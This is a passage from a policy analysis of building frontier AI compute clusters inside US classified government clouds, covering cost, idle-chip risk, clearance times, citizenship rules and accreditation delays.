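The multiples are only a rough guide because they compare a contract ceiling, a plan and actual spending. The agencies may have ordered much less than $600 million. Amazon set the $50 billion limit itself and can spend less. Forecasts also change. In October, Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Not all the money already spent went into AI, since AWS accounted for only about two-thirds of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter.

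Amazon's government program looks closer to frontier scale when measured by electrical power. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, excluding cooling. The government program's 1.3 gigawatts would be 25 percent more, if that figure also excludes cooling. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

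But Amazon's program covers six regions, and an even split would give each about 217 megawatts, a fifth of the capacity at the single New Carlisle site. The announcement does not give the actual split, so GovCloud, which has no air gap, could get most of the program's capacity.

In August 2026 Amazon and Nvidia said they would install 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, for classified government work at IL6 and above. That equals 5 percent of the 2 million GPUs Amazon plans to add worldwide in 2027 and 2028.

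By the time those chips arrive, 100,000 may not be a frontier cluster. In August 2024 the most powerful AI data center had the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that pace it would have passed a million by November 2026. A newer chip does the work of several H100s, so the government's 100,000 would still make a large cluster, though probably not one of the largest.

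Amazon evidently believes it can expand its government regions far beyond what C2S required. But a developer that wanted a site like New Carlisle would take up most of the new capacity, which Amazon is building for government customers.

Security must add something to the price, because the provider has to dedicate machines to the site, guard the building and pay cleared staff. It is hard to estimate how much from Amazon's plan. Its $50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, but the $50 billion covers both classified regions and GovCloud, and Amazon does not say how much would go on chips. A fair estimate would need prices for the same cluster inside and outside the security boundary. On a $10 billion cluster, even a 10 percent premium would be $1 billion, more than the C2S ceiling.

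### Who pays for idle machines

Larry Taxson, the CIA official who helps agencies buy services under C2E, said the CIA had a lot of GPU capacity available through the contract, according to Data Center Dynamics. He did not want to keep pushing providers for capabilities that would then "stay dormant", and he was considering small, specialized language models, which need fewer chips. The same article describes the agency as short of computing power for large language models. The CIA may have had enough chips for its officers' work at the time but too few for the largest models. Taxson's remarks probably date from 2024, so demand may have grown since.

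The concern dates back to C2S. Wheeler quotes the official who chose Amazon in 2013, who wrote that its approach would "increase the likelihood of adoption". Amazon has since found more ways to fill its classified regions. Defense contractors can now rent space in the Secret region, as MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives* reports, and the intelligence agencies can earn credits for moving their systems to Amazon's cloud.

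A frontier developer would keep nearly every chip in the cluster busy while it remained a customer. If the developer ran out of money or fell out with the government, the whole cluster would go idle at once, and few other cleared customers could use one that size.

Idle chips lose value quickly. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, Fitzgerald reports, and this equipment made up about 65 percent of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A $10 billion cluster with the same mix would contain $6.5 billion of such equipment, which would lose about $3 million in value a day. After 200 idle days, the loss would roughly equal the C2S ceiling.

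C2S shared this risk through Amazon's guaranteed minimum of $25 million, about 17 percent of its $148 million evaluated price. As an illustration, the same share of a $10 billion cluster would be:

- $25 million ÷ $148 million ≈ 0.17
- 0.17 × $10 billion ≈ $1.7 billion

The ratio may not carry over, because the $148 million was mostly the price of sample orders over about five years, not a construction cost. The $10 billion would be the cost of building the cluster, and the owner would have to charge customers more than that over the cluster's life to make a profit.

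Amazon's guaranteed minimum also covered only one year. The evaluated price averages about $30 million a year over five years, so by that measure the minimum was about 84 percent of a year's business. For a cluster earning $2.5 billion a year, the same share would be $2.1 billion. Amazon may also have accepted a low minimum because having the CIA as a customer would reassure other customers, whereas a provider today could sell the same chips commercially.

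Amazon is apparently carrying the risk of its government program, since the announcement mentions no minimum purchase. It has less cash to spare than it did a year ago. The company burned $42.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, mostly because of capital spending, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). A year earlier it had generated $14.8 billion. A provider in that position would probably ask for a firm commitment before building a huge secure cluster for one company.

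That commitment could come from the developer. Meta has committed $21 billion to CoreWeave, according to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), so very large commitments to rent computing are already normal commercially. Such a commitment would be riskier inside a government boundary, because the developer might have to keep paying for machines it could not use if officials withdrew the site's accreditation or the developer's permission to use the site. The developer would have good reason to ask the government to cover that loss, even if it accepted the ordinary risk that its own business might shrink.

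### Who needs a clearance

A developer can order chips faster than it can get security clearances for the people who would use them. In the last quarter of 2025, the fastest 90% of clearances for contractors' employees took an average of 227 days at the Top Secret level and 156 days at the Secret level, according to ClearanceJobs (2026).

The government's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* gives much lower figures for the following quarter, 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret. But these cover only the background investigation. *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, notes that they leave out the steps before the investigation and the decision after it. Another article on the site, *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, puts the whole process at 205 days for high-risk positions in late 2025, against a target of 75. High-risk positions include those that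 need a Top Secret clearance.

All of these figures may be unreliable, because GAO found that 86 percent of the clearance timeliness data it analyzed were inaccurate. The trend is also uncertain. Initial Top Secret clearances took longer on average between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, according to GAO, but investigations have since become faster. The clearance agency hopes AI will speed them up further. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who said the agency was trying to use AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human.

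The government could also process AI staff's clearances first. The clearance agency had about 100,000 investigations open in early 2026, so 2,000 applicants from AI companies would add only 2 percent to its caseload.

Faster clearance would not help foreign citizens, because the rules for Secret clouds require US citizenship. AI laboratories recruit heavily from abroad, so for some of them the citizenship rule could be a bigger obstacle than the wait. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers, 200 of them foreign citizens. Those 200 could not work inside a Secret cloud at all. The 300 Americans would each wait 227 days, or about 187 years of work in total, though most could do useful work elsewhere in the meantime.

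How much this matters depends on who has to enter the building. A technician who replaces broken servers has to go in but does not need to read the weights. A researcher needs to see how the model performs but may never need to go in. Very few people need to be able to copy the weights, and some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people.

A small cleared team may be enough. The Defense Department has already run Claude on classified networks without giving Anthropic's staff access to the deployed copy. DISA requires a provider's Secret cloud to have at least five people with the most thorough background check, which suggests the most trusted group can be small. A developer could recruit operators who already hold clearances, or hire a contractor such as Leidos, which has more than 50,000 employees and will handle accreditation and security for CoreWeave's classified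 cloud. The developer's researchers would work outside the secure system, sending in their training programs and getting back test scores and charts.

**Security restrictions could slow research.** Long training runs sometimes stop because chips fail or the model starts to learn badly. The person who wrote the program may be best able to find the fault, but she may not be allowed to see what went wrong. On a $10 billion cluster, a day spent explaining the problem to her through a cleared operator would waste about $3 million of equipment time. Delays would affect smaller experiments more often. A researcher who normally runs five experiments in a day, each based on the previous result, would need five days if reviewers took a day to release each result.

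The first case is convincing for serving a finished model, since agencies already do it. It is also plausible for one large training run if the developer has tested the program thoroughly elsewhere. It is much weaker for everyday research, because researchers often do not know what they need to look at until something surprises them. If they also had to work inside, the developer could lose some of its best staff because of the citizenship rule.

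A private site built to similar standards would avoid the citizenship rule, but the developer's checks would probably be less likely than the government's to catch a spy prepared by a foreign state.

### Chips that age during the checks

Commercial builders take the largest AI data centers from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* reports a talk in which an AWS executive said the company had cut the time between signing a lease and having a site ready from about 30 months to 12. He was describing AWS data centers in general, not its classified ones.

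A classified site also needs an approved building and an official's authorization. Amazon opened the CIA's cloud nearly 18 months after winning the C2S contract. IBM's protest interrupted the work, but the site was small by today's standards. The CIA's draft terms for C2E later gave each provider 270 days to open a Top Secret service.

A computing cluster can become outdated while it waits for approval. Amazon expects its Trainium4 chip in the second half of 2027, with ten times the computing performance of Trainium3. If the company is right, a Trainium3 cluster that waited through 2027 for approval could open with chips a tenth as fast as Amazon's newest.

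The loss depends on how long the chips sit unused. The table assumes that a chip stays close to state of the art for two years and usable for six.

| Wait between delivery and approval | Share of its two leading years lost | Share of its six usable years lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 1% |
| 6 months | 25% | 8% |
| 12 months | 50% | 17% |

An intelligence agency that wants to run a finished model for six years could accept a six-month wait. The same wait would hurt a frontier developer much more, because it competes to train the best model and would lose a quarter of the time that a chip is at the leading edge. The agencies also tolerated a seven-month delay before Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached Amazon's Top Secret cloud, and by then its developer was working on newer models.

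The developer could avoid much of this loss by having officials inspect the building and approve the general design while the chips were still on order. Walls, guards and power lines do not become outdated every two years, and Google expects its data centers to last between seven and 40 years. Once the chips were installed, officials would only have to check the machines.

Replacing the chips later might be easier if officials treated the new ones as a change to an approved system. The provider could give DISA the required 30 days' notice before the chips arrived. Assessors would still have to retest the system, and someone would have to check that nobody had tampered with the new hardware on its way to the site.

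Purchasing has also become faster, according to CIA Director Ratcliffe, who says his agency now takes less than six months instead of 12 to 24 (Edwards, 2026, *AWS Launches $1B IC Cloud Incentive Program, Expands AI Investments*). That helps if the government is paying for the site, but the building still has to be accredited separately.

Accredited space may therefore run short before chips or electricity do. The Next Web expects this for CoreWeave, which has more than a gigawatt of active power but can put classified machines only in rooms an official has approved. The government could approve large buildings before a developer signed up to use them. It would first have to change the rule that ties clearance of a company's building to a classified contract, and someone would have to pay for the building if no developer came.
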